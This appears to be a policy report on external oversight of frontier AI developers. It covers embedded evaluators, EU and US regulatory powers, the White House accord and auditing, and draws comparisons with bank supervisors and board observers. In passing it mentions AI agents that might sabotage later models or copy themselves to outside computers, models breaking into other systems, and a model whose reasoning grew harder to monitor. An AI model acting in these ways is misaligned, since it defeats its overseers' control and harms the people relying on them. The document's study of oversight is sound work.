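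The case for a continuous presence is that developers change their models and safeguards so often that findings soon go out of date. An evaluator on a fixed visit may also run out of time just after discovering something important. OpenAI's investigators needed three times as long as planned, and got the extra time only because the company agreed. A permanent team may grow too close to the staff it works beside, as bank examiners sometimes do, so the paper suggests that colleagues based elsewhere should review its findings.

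**Terms of access.** Under the paper's proposals, evaluators would get any relevant information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. This would let them follow up discoveries nobody anticipated when drafting the contract. The developer could require them to use its laptops, log what they did and restrict what they took away. But if it controlled their notes too tightly, it could influence what they were able to report.

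The contract should also protect evaluators from lawsuits over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, because they might otherwise test less or soften their conclusions. Evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest and could not accept payment that depended on their findings. Charnock and colleagues also discuss rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining a developer they have assessed, or one of its competitors. They reject a ban on everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few people have the necessary expertise.

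**Publication.** Developers would be more willing to take part if they could keep the results private, but the public would then learn little or nothing. A bare statement that a review took place might mislead readers into thinking the company had passed. A summary reveals more, but readers can't check the evidence behind its conclusions. The paper therefore favours detailed reports. The developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive passages, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish a response saying which recommendations it accepted, when it would carry them out and why it had rejected the others.

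One option in the paper, an exit clause, would undo much of this. It would let the developer block publication of the findings, so that the public learned only the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the clause might persuade reluctant companies to participate, but they recommend that developers have no power to block findings. That seems right, since a company would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were worst.

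**Escalation.** METR's public account of its March visit describes no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a serious weakness. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, to be responsible for the company's response. If the response was inadequate, the evaluator could go to the board or another oversight body. At Anthropic that could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors.

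The last resort would be a largely unredacted report to a government agency, for example about a likely breach of the law or an imminent danger. Companies would have to agree to this in advance, and the paper concedes that many may refuse while assessments remain voluntary. It also does not specify how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board. An agreement would need to define that threshold, or the evaluator and the company would argue about it during an emergency. Individual evaluators should in any case keep their legal right to act as whistleblowers.

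### Trade secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Developers have reason to worry that evaluators working in their offices will learn trade secrets. People in an office overhear conversations, see projects unrelated to their task and learn how the engineers approach problems, and a contract can't make them forget what they learned. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating evaluators away from unrelated work, limiting their access to what they need, and making them wait before joining a competitor. An evaluator bound by a waiting period could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move to a rival at once.

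Letting evaluators work on site may also be safer than giving them the same access remotely. Remote access means sending sensitive material or login details over the internet to an organisation whose security may be weaker than the developer's. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a similar theft from an evaluator with deeper remote access would put more at risk.

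The legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator may find that a safeguard does not work as the company has publicly claimed, and a court may later order the evaluator or the company to hand over the evidence. The American bank Capital One, for example, had to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. The agreement can require the evaluator to warn the company of such a demand and to seek confidential treatment. But Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would be worthless. While participation is voluntary, companies can avoid the risk by keeping evaluators out, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

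Assessments also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would help, and much of the work resembles what a company already does for a new employee. This burden looks small compared with the consequences of a serious failure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI temporarily slowed model development and reported great cost and delays to its research. A shortage of qualified evaluators may be the bigger constraint, since evaluators working inside one company have less time to test models elsewhere.

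### Evaluators as the company's guests

Nuclear plants and banks must admit their regulators' inspectors, but an AI developer invites its evaluators. It also chooses which organisation they come from, negotiates what they can examine and can end the arrangement. Anthropic made its commitment on its own and could withdraw it, although Amodei called the access permanent.

The evaluators cannot give orders. If they discover a dangerous weakness, they can tell the company, publish what the agreement allows, or leave. The company also does not have to let their private findings reach a government. Officials can read the published reports, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the OpenAI incident in September. But a public report may leave out the details a regulator would need to act.

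METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs the developers' permission to work inside them, which can influence an evaluator much as a salary would. METR's admission about its OpenAI report is direct evidence of this pressure, although outsiders cannot tell how much the pressure changed the report.

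These evaluators may inform the public sooner than bank examiners, whose warnings to Silicon Valley Bank became public only after it collapsed. METR published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring within about two months of finding them, while the company was still operating normally.

### Who is independent enough?

After the chief executives made their promises, a dispute broke out over who should do the work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluation groups as too close to the leading developers. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR.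 Developers and safety officials answer that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well placed to judge its models.

Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people see advanced AI as a grave danger. An evaluator who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might be too harsh, whereas one with friends or family at a developer might be too lenient. METR's published work does not fit either description neatly. METR reported serious weaknesses at Anthropic but concluded that they did not overturn the company's main claims.

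The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Consultancies such as Accenture and the defence contractor Booz Allen have more staff and fewer ties to the AI safety movement, but they make money by helping clients use AI and may not want to offend the companies that supply it. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. The developers would have the expertise, but they would also have a strong incentive to look for a rival's secrets, and few would let a competitor see the internal systems that matter most.

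Anthropic has adopted some rules of its own, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These rules don't cover marriages, friendships or the wish to be invited back. Disclosure would help readers judge personal ties, and several evaluators with different backgrounds could check one another's work, much as federal bank examiners correct lenient state ones. But they can do so only if they examine the same systems, and a biosecurity group and a team that tests agents may never look at the same evidence. The developer would also still choose all the evaluators. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary efforts were good but rested only on their goodwill, which was not enough.

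## Plans for public supervisors and auditors inside AI developers

Governments that do not want to rely on developers' goodwill can send in their own officials, make companies hire auditors, or support an industry-funded regulator. By December 2026, the European Union could order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. American plans depended on voluntary promises or on state audits that had not yet begun.

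### Peter Wills's case for supervision

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should oversee AI developers much as they oversee large banks. Officials would have broad rights to information and discretion over what to examine and how to respond. Wills accepts that this discretion is risky, because supervisors have power and are sometimes not very accountable. He therefore argues that a government should choose supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve its goal, the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could actually work.

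Wills concludes that frontier AI developers meet this test. Policy has to prevent AI from doing immense harm while preserving its benefits, and Wills argues that only supervision can do both. The history of bank regulation supports part of this argument. Banks obeyed the letter of the rule on year-long credit lines while taking the risks it was supposed to limit, and AI developers change their products much faster than banks do.

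Bank supervisors can question staff, read records, attend internal meetings, and make employees discuss business only through channels that supervisors can search later. At an AI developer, officials would probably want all the evidence that the company's own safety staff rely on, or should rely on. That includes records of a model's step-by-step reasoning, logs of its outputs with users' names removed, and versions of the model trained not to refuse requests, which testers use to find out what it can do. Some investigations would require access to the model's internal workings, or to its training data if someone might have tampered with it. Officials would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

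Supervisors would usually begin by asking whether the company manages its risks well. If an answer did not satisfy them, they could investigate further, for example by repeating a safety test that had produced a surprising result.

Wills would let supervisors prohibit or delay the deployment of a model, order changes to it, or reverse its deployment. METR's evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI lack these powers. The powers would help even supervisors who never used them, because a company is more likely to answer an informal question from someone who can delay a launch.

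A law based on this proposal would have to define "deployment" carefully. Developers often use a new model for their own research before they release it. If the word covered only public releases, supervisors could do nothing about a dangerous model that a developer was using internally.

### Continuous attention and dedicated teams

According to a later argument for supervising AI developers, having an official in the building matters less than watching the company continuously and having a team that works only on that company.

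Continuous supervision combines frequent light checks with occasional thorough ones. Officials would receive regular reports and automatic data feeds, meet directors and engineers, and sometimes ask questions without warning. Developers now concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models. But between releases, AI agents doing research inside the company might sabotage a later model or copy themselves to outside computers, and thieves might steal an unreleased model.

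A dedicated team would learn how one company's systems work, how its managers think about risk and whom to ask about a problem. The team and the company would also have reason to cooperate, since they would expect to deal with each other for years. Such teams are expensive, but only three to six American companies work at the frontier, and the government could charge them fees to cover the cost.

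Nuclear inspectors have to be at the plant because the danger lies in physical equipment. AI supervisors, like bank supervisors, mostly need digital information, and British bank supervisors already work mainly from their own offices. The main exception is close examination of a model's internal workings, which officials should probably do on the company's premises so that nobody can steal the model in transit.

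This argument fits the record of banks and nuclear plants, where officials had ample access before the worst failures but did not understand what they saw or did not act on it. But supervisors working remotely can't read everything a company produces, so they depend on its staff to select and summarise, and people who want to hide something can talk in person. A team in the building has a slightly better chance of noticing. Dedicated teams are more exposed to regulatory capture, wherever they work.

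### No agreed measure of safety

Nuclear engineers can estimate how likely a reactor's core is to be damaged in a given year. Banks calculate their "value at risk", an estimate of how much they could lose over a set period under all but the worst conditions. AI developers have no accepted equivalent of either measure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that models soon reach the top scores on standard tests, and that testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A certificate is also of little use if the system changes soon after the test.

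The lack of a reliable measure of risk is a weak objection to giving supervisors access and discretion. If such a measure existed, a government could set a limit and would need supervisors less. Tarullo defends bank supervision partly by arguing that nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly.

The lack of a measure is a bigger problem when a supervisor wants to block a release. The supervisor has to justify that decision to the company, and perhaps to a court, and may seem arbitrary without an accepted standard. The Fed's examiners were slow to act against Silicon Valley Bank even though they had liquidity figures to cite. Supervisors of AI developers, with less solid evidence, would probably hesitate longer. A law could help by requiring the developer to prove that its model is safe enough, but someone would still have to set the threshold.

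Better tests would not settle every dispute, because some of the choices are not scientific. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI's published safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. During tests of dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused to do the task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model was able to do the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

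Martino Lena proposes that the regulator publish a list of the points in a model's development at which companies have to make such judgements. Each developer would record what it decided and why. The regulator could then compare companies and challenge those whose choices looked unusual, without first defining "safe". This would help supervisors ask better questions, but it would not establish when they should refuse a release.

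### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has had three main powers:

- Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if the documents do not settle whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
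- Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures. These include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it from the EU market or recalling it.

The last power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office can therefore stop a company from offering a model in Europe, but not elsewhere. The Act also deals mainly with models on the EU market, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research may fall largely outside it.

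None of these three articles lets officials enter a developer's offices. The Commission does have that power over the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, may also allow entry in some cases. Where a company builds a product such as a chatbot on its own model, the article gives the AI Office the powers of a national product-safety authority over that product, which can include entering business premises. But European law doesn't let EU officials enter offices in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

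The AI Office also has few people for the job. Before its new powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, with just over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If its teams were as large as the Fed's at the biggest banks in 2014, the whole unit could cover two or three developers.

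In practice, most enforcement goes through a voluntary code of practice, and the Commission presumes that companies following the code comply with the Act. Martino Lena objects that the code specifies when developers must disclose information but lets them decide much of what is relevant and how to describe it. The AI Office can ask for more information, but it needs to know what is missing to do so.

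### Hungary's Frontier AI Safety Team

In October 2026, Hungary's government published an informal discussion paper proposing that the EU go further by creating a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of experts from across the bloc. According to Bede (2026), these experts would join a developer's work while it was still building and testing a model. They would assess the risks and could intervene if necessary, including by slowing or stopping the development of a model they judged dangerous.

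That power would be stronger than those the AI Office has now, because it would apply before a model reached the market. It would also go beyond Wills's proposal if that proposal lets supervisors act only on deployment.

The plan's main advocate is Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology. Arriving at a meeting of EU telecoms ministers in Brussels on 1 December, he argued that the EU should act together and seek an international agreement on AI safety. He welcomed Amodei's call for outside experts to take part in development and testing, but thought companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and governments had to take over the effort. Martino Lena supports the plan with reservations, arguing that access is necessary but would leave developers' own definitions of safety in place.

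In December the proposal was a discussion paper with no legal force. Hungary cannot turn it into EU law alone, since the Commission normally has to propose legislation, and Tanács was still urging his colleagues to move from studies and declarations to concrete measures. Enforcement would also be difficult, because most frontier developers work outside the EU. The EU could require companies to admit the team before selling models in Europe, but a company might then release its models there late or not at all.

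### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

American companies made their most prominent joint promise on 29 September 2026, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Later official statements list xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI. The accord covers AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

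The two-page accord sets out four layers of protection that each company should set up, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The first is a set of controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems, as several had done that summer. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix any faults. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

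The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for building the technical controls |
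| 31 January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for these controls into effect, and try to convene the board committee to check compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The promise about the board committee is also weaker than the others, since each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

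The auditors report to the company's board, and the accord does not require them to send their findings to the government or publish them. They cannot stop a training run or a release. The board committee could press managers to delay one, but boards could already do that. An independent committee is also less secure at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors who sit on it.

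The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that AI companies should police themselves. A company that lied in public about its audits might still break consumer-protection or securities law, but one that openly missed a deadline would probably risk only embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. That displeasure can harm a company, as it did when the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But it is unpredictable, and officials can punish companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

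*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. The question is still fair, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm with little experience of frontier models and giving it a narrow task.

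The federal government is in a poor position to check the results itself. The voluntary early access that began in June 2026 gives it no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. In November the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI safety body, was left without a leader, according to Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026).

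The accord could still be useful. The companies commit to meet regularly and agree on standards, and they accept that legislators may eventually turn the accord's measures into law. If the first audits are serious, legislators will have working examples to copy.

### Audits under state law

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

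California and New York instead adopted laws that rely on disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is small.

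The Illinois duty is firmer than the White House Accord because a developer cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient. But it starts a year later, and an annual audit may come many months after the decisions it examines, when the company may already have replaced the model. The duty also does not require developers to pass the audit. An auditor can expose a bad safeguard and give state officials grounds to investigate, but cannot order the company to hold back its next model.

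### A regulator modelled on FINRA

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body, a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The September accord did not create such a body.

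Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process proved effective, it would be required for releasing a model in the United States.

The comparison with FINRA depends on that second stage. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the industry. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. A voluntary body for AI would have none of this authority, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to grant it.

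The Council on Foreign Relations article supports the general idea but identifies several problems beyond the lack of good measurements, including funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and the crisis destroyed much of the public's trust in them. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members can develop conflicts of interest too. The article therefore recommends that only neutral, non-industry money pay for writing the standards, though developers could still fund shared testing equipment.

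Secrecy would also be harder to maintain than in finance. Tests of frontier models could reveal new ways to attack computer systems, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies. If intelligence agencies took charge of the body for that reason, the public and allied governments might stop trusting its findings. Allies may in any case be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that American companies fund.

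Outside evaluators also lack guaranteed access. Developers currently let them test models one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, as Martino Lena reports. Days later, Amodei promised to host outside evaluators permanently.

During the voluntary stage, the new body could not block any model. Later it could keep a model off the American market if the developer refused to submit it for testing. The law would determine whether it could also block a model that did badly on the tests, since Congress could require developers to take part without requiring them to pass.

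## Government observers and appointed directors on bank boards

A government observer or appointed director can hear a company's board discuss a decision before it is made, while supervisors and auditors mostly examine what the company has already done. The US Treasury gained this access at dozens of small banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and India's central bank can add directors to the board of any private bank it is concerned about.

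### Missed dividends and the US Treasury

Between October 2008 and December 2009, the Treasury invested almost $205 billion in 707 banks and other lenders, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2014). In return it usually took preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, chose preferred shares over ordinary ones because he did not want to appear to be nationalising the banks. The preferred shares carried votes on only a few matters, such as the creation of new shares that would rank above the Treasury's.

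The dividend was 5% a year for the first five years and 9% after that. A bank's board could skip it, but once the bank had missed six quarterly payments, consecutive or not, the Treasury could elect up to two directors. Mondaq's *The TARP Capital Purchase Program* compares this term to a New York Stock Exchange rule on preferred shares. The Treasury had therefore bargained for a protection that private investors commonly get.

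Observers had a weaker legal basis than appointed directors. After a bank missed its fifth payment, the Treasury's policy was to ask if it could send an employee to board meetings. SIGTARP's *Quarterly Report to Congress* (2013), from the special inspector general who oversaw the rescue, lists only two banks where the Treasury had a contractual right to send an observer. At the others, it needed the bank's consent. In April 2013, Tor and Stovall, in *SNL Report*, counted 48 banks that had agreed and 12 that had refused. One of the 12, Saigon National Bank in California, had missed all 17 of its payments.

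The observers went to listen, and they learned how serious the bank's problems were and how its directors were responding. The Treasury used their reports to decide whether new directors would help. Bank examiners had much wider access to the books, but their job was to keep the bank safe, while the Treasury also had an investment to recover. Once the Treasury elected a director, it withdrew its observer.

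The timetable excluded most of the banks that had threatened the financial system. The first dividends fell due in February 2009, so no bank could miss six before May 2010, and all but one of the largest had left the programme by the end of 2009. Officials had other ways to influence those banks. In October 2008, Paulson had called nine chief executives to Washington, where he and other officials told them to accept a combined $125 billion.

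### Fifteen banks with Treasury directors

Tor and Stovall found that 103 banks had missed at least six payments by April 2013, but the Treasury had elected directors at only 15. In September, SIGTARP counted 132 banks where the Treasury could elect directors, though it had still done so at only 15. DS News later quoted SIGTARP's complaint that the Treasury "had rarely exercised" this right and seemed to be giving up on it.

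The Treasury concentrated on banks where it had invested more than $25 million and thought a new director could contribute. It used search firms to find candidates, most of whom had spent more than 20 years in banking. The banks paid the appointees the same as other directors.

The U.S. Treasury's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the directors appointed to bank boards after missed dividends were not government employees and did not represent the Treasury. They owed shareholders the same duties as the other directors. They could not make the bank pay the missed dividends, and regulators sometimes barred weak banks from paying because they needed to keep their capital.

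The 15 banks that received directors did fairly well afterwards. Shares in the nine that were publicly traded rose by a median of 50% after the directors arrived, compared with 28% for an index of bank shares over the same periods. Nine of the 15 banks also repaid the Treasury or took steps towards doing so, such as agreeing to a merger.

This is weak evidence that the directors helped. The Treasury had picked banks where it expected directors to be useful, and the shares started from depressed prices. Many banks without Treasury directors also caught up on their dividends, including several in the last quarter of 2012. A rising share price also didn't mean that taxpayers gained. Old Second Bancorp, an Illinois bank with a Treasury-appointed director, was among those whose shares beat the index, but the Treasury lost $47 million of its $73 million investment when it sold its stake at auction.

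SIGTARP's *Banks and Credit Unions in Tarp’s CDCI Program Face Challenges* (2014) describes a few more cases from a smaller programme for banks and credit unions in poor communities. Under that programme, the Treasury could elect directors only after eight missed payments.

| Institution | What the Treasury did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| First American International | Asked to send an observer in February 2013; the bank refused | The bank paid what it owed |
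| First Vernon Bancshares | Sent an observer | The bank paid what it owed |
| Premier Bancorp | Did not ask, despite six missed payments | Its bank failed in March 2012 |
| PGB Holdings | Sent no observer and elected no directors | It had missed 12 payments by March 2014 |

SIGTARP concluded that the Treasury could influence banks just by making clear that it would use its rights. The first two cases fit that view, though both banks may have been healthier than the others. Premier might well have failed even with an observer at its board meetings.

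From 2012 the Treasury auctioned many of its remaining bank shares to private investors, who also acquired the right to appoint directors. SIGTARP's *The Legacy of TARP’s Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2015) objected that these investors had no duty to pursue the rescue's public aims and usually had no ties to the towns the banks served. Some banks hurried to buy out the investors at a premium. A government whose shares carry a right to appoint directors should therefore make that right lapse when it sells the shares.

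### The Reserve Bank of India's additional directors

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and banking regulator, can appoint directors to a private bank's board without owning shares in the bank or waiting for it to miss dividends. Section 36AB of the Banking Regulation Act 1949 lets it appoint additional directors when it thinks this necessary for banking policy, the public interest, the bank or its depositors. They serve for up to three years at a time, and the RBI can remove them at will. The Act protects them from liability for anything they do in good faith.

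On 24 December 2021, the RBI appointed Yogesh Dayal, one of its chief general managers, to the board of RBL Bank for two years (Business Today, *RBI appoints Yogesh K Dayal as an additional director*, 2021). RBL's chief executive, Vishwavir Ahuja, went on leave at the same time, with six months left in his term. The bank's shares then fell by about 18% (ICICI Direct, *RBI announcement triggers steep decline in RBL bank share*). Investors heard both pieces of news together, so it is unclear how much of the fall the appointment caused.

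The Reserve Bank of India quickly told depositors that they need not react to speculation. It reported that RBL's capital was 16.33% of its risk-weighted assets and that its liquid assets were 153% of what it would need in a month of heavy withdrawals, against a required 100%. But it also said that it adds directors when a board "needs closer support in regulatory / supervisory matters", which is unlikely to have reassured every depositor. RBL's deposits fell by about 3% in the last quarter of 2021, though only the final week of that quarter came after the appointment. They had more than recovered by the end of March 2022.

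A new chief executive took over in mid-2022. Dayal's term ended in December 2023 and the RBI did not replace him, which Board Stewardship's *No RBI appointed Director on RBL Board now, as Dayal’s term ends* presented as a good sign for the bank. His contribution is unknown because the board's discussions are private.

Yes Bank, a larger private lender, fared much worse. The RBI appointed R. Gandhi, a former deputy governor, to its board in May 2019. Over the following months the bank failed to raise the capital it needed, and its deposits more than halved in the year to March 2020. On 5 March the authorities limited withdrawals to 50,000 rupees (about $680) per depositor, and the RBI took control from the board. The shares lost more than half their value the next day. State Bank of India then led a rescue, and the limit on withdrawals ended within two weeks. Gandhi had been on the board for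 almost ten months when the RBI took control, but one experienced director could not provide the missing capital or make others provide it.

### Can a regulator sit on the board it judges?

Indian officials have debated this question for years, mainly because the RBI also had representatives on the boards of state-owned banks. Raghuram Rajan, a former RBI governor, told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that these nominees created an illusion that the regulator was in control. He said they had no experience of commercial lending and could do little more than check that the bank followed its procedures. He added that nearly every governor had asked the government for permission to withdraw them.

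One objection is that the regulator may later have to punish a decision that its own official supported or failed to oppose. The bank's managers can cite the official's silence as approval. Depositors may also assume that the central bank backs any bank with a central bank official on its board, and blame the central bank if that bank fails.

Supporters can reply that a troubled bank needs someone who will quickly notice when its managers ignore a warning, and that appointments under section 36AB are temporary. The RBI can also reduce the conflict by choosing people who do not supervise the bank, such as Dayal, who ran the RBI's communications department, and Gandhi, who had retired. But an official from another department may know less about the bank's weaknesses, and the RBI is still responsible for choosing that person.

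Section 36 of the same Act also lets the RBI send officers to watch a bank's board meetings, give their views and report back. These officers do not vote, so the RBI has less reason to defend the board's decisions later. For the same reason, a government that already regulates AI developers would usually do better to send them observers than directors.

### What an observer can see and say

An observer without a power like the RBI's depends almost entirely on a contract. The contract usually gives the observer notice of every board meeting and the same papers that directors receive. But directors also do business in committees, on the boards of subsidiaries and by written consent without meeting. A right to attend "board meetings" may cover none of these, so the contract has to list them.

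Companies have a good reason to exclude the observer while their lawyers give advice, because an American court may refuse to keep that advice secret if an outsider heard it. But at an AI developer, lawyers would probably join the discussions a government most wants to hear, such as those about a serious incident or a disputed release. A board could exclude the observer from an entire discussion by keeping a lawyer present throughout. An agreement can limit this by letting the board exclude the observer only during the legal advice itself, and by requiring the chair to record each exclusion and the reason for it.

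Directors can also settle a matter by telephone and then approve it at the meeting without debate, and no contract can entirely prevent this. An observer who notices that the board never argues about its largest decisions should ask where they were discussed, but cannot force anyone to answer. A director is in a stronger position because directors have a legal right to the company's records and can vote against anything the others refuse to explain.

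Observers have less power than directors, but they can also face less legal liability. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), investors sued two observers over misleading documents for a sale of shares. A US federal appeals court held that the law did not make the observers liable in the way that directors are, because they could not vote, shareholders could not remove them, and their loyalty was to the firm that had placed them there. However, under English law, someone whose instructions the board habitually follows can become a "shadow director", with a director's duties.

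### Whom an appointed director serves

| | Treasury observer | Treasury-elected director | RBI additional director |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government could act | After five missed payments, by policy | After six missed payments, by contract | Whenever the RBI thinks it necessary, by statute |
| Could the bank refuse? | Yes, at almost every bank | No | No |
| Who served | A Treasury employee | Usually an experienced banker from outside government | A serving or former RBI official, in the two cases above |
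| Vote | None | One | One |
| Loyalty | The Treasury | The bank and its shareholders | The bank, though the RBI can dismiss the director |

The Treasury avoided divided loyalties by choosing outsiders and stating publicly that they did not represent it. An RBI official serving as a director is in a more awkward position, because the official has a legal duty to serve the bank but the RBI controls the official's career. Protection from liability makes it easier to find people willing to serve, but does not resolve what they should do when the RBI and the bank want different things.

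A government-appointed director on an AI developer's board would face the same problem if a minister wanted a model held back for national security reasons. The director could vote for a delay only after concluding that it was right for the company, though at a public benefit corporation the director could also consider the company's stated public purpose. A government that wants its instructions followed needs a power of its own, such as a licensing law or a veto in the company's charter.

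### Microsoft's observer at OpenAI

One private investor, Microsoft, has already had an observer on the board of a frontier AI developer. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no representative on the board, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Altman returned within days under a largely new board, and at the end of the month OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. An observer might have given Microsoft earlier warning of the dismissal but could not have voted against it.

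In December 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked for views on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a wider inquiry into AI partnerships the following month, and the European Commission was also examining the relationship. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that an observer was unnecessary. It did not mention the inquiries. Apple, which the press had expected to receive a similar seat, did not take one. OpenAI planned regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead. In 2025 it agreed with California on a different set of observation rights.

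In January 2025, the FTC and the Department of Justice argued in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that competitors could not use observers to avoid the American ban on shared directors. They were concerned that an observer hears a rival's plans even without a vote. A government is not a competitor in the same sense, but one that sent observers to several AI developers would learn the secrets of each. It would need to stop its observers from carrying information between companies, especially if it also owned shares in one of them.

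## What Delaware and California obtained in OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose a reorganisation of OpenAI. In exchange, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit that controls the company would have a veto over some corporate changes, the power to halt the release of a model, and an observer on the company's board. The two states mainly have a right to advance notice of changes to this arrangement.

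### How charity law reached an AI developer

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. To raise money, the nonprofit later created a for-profit company, which it controlled.

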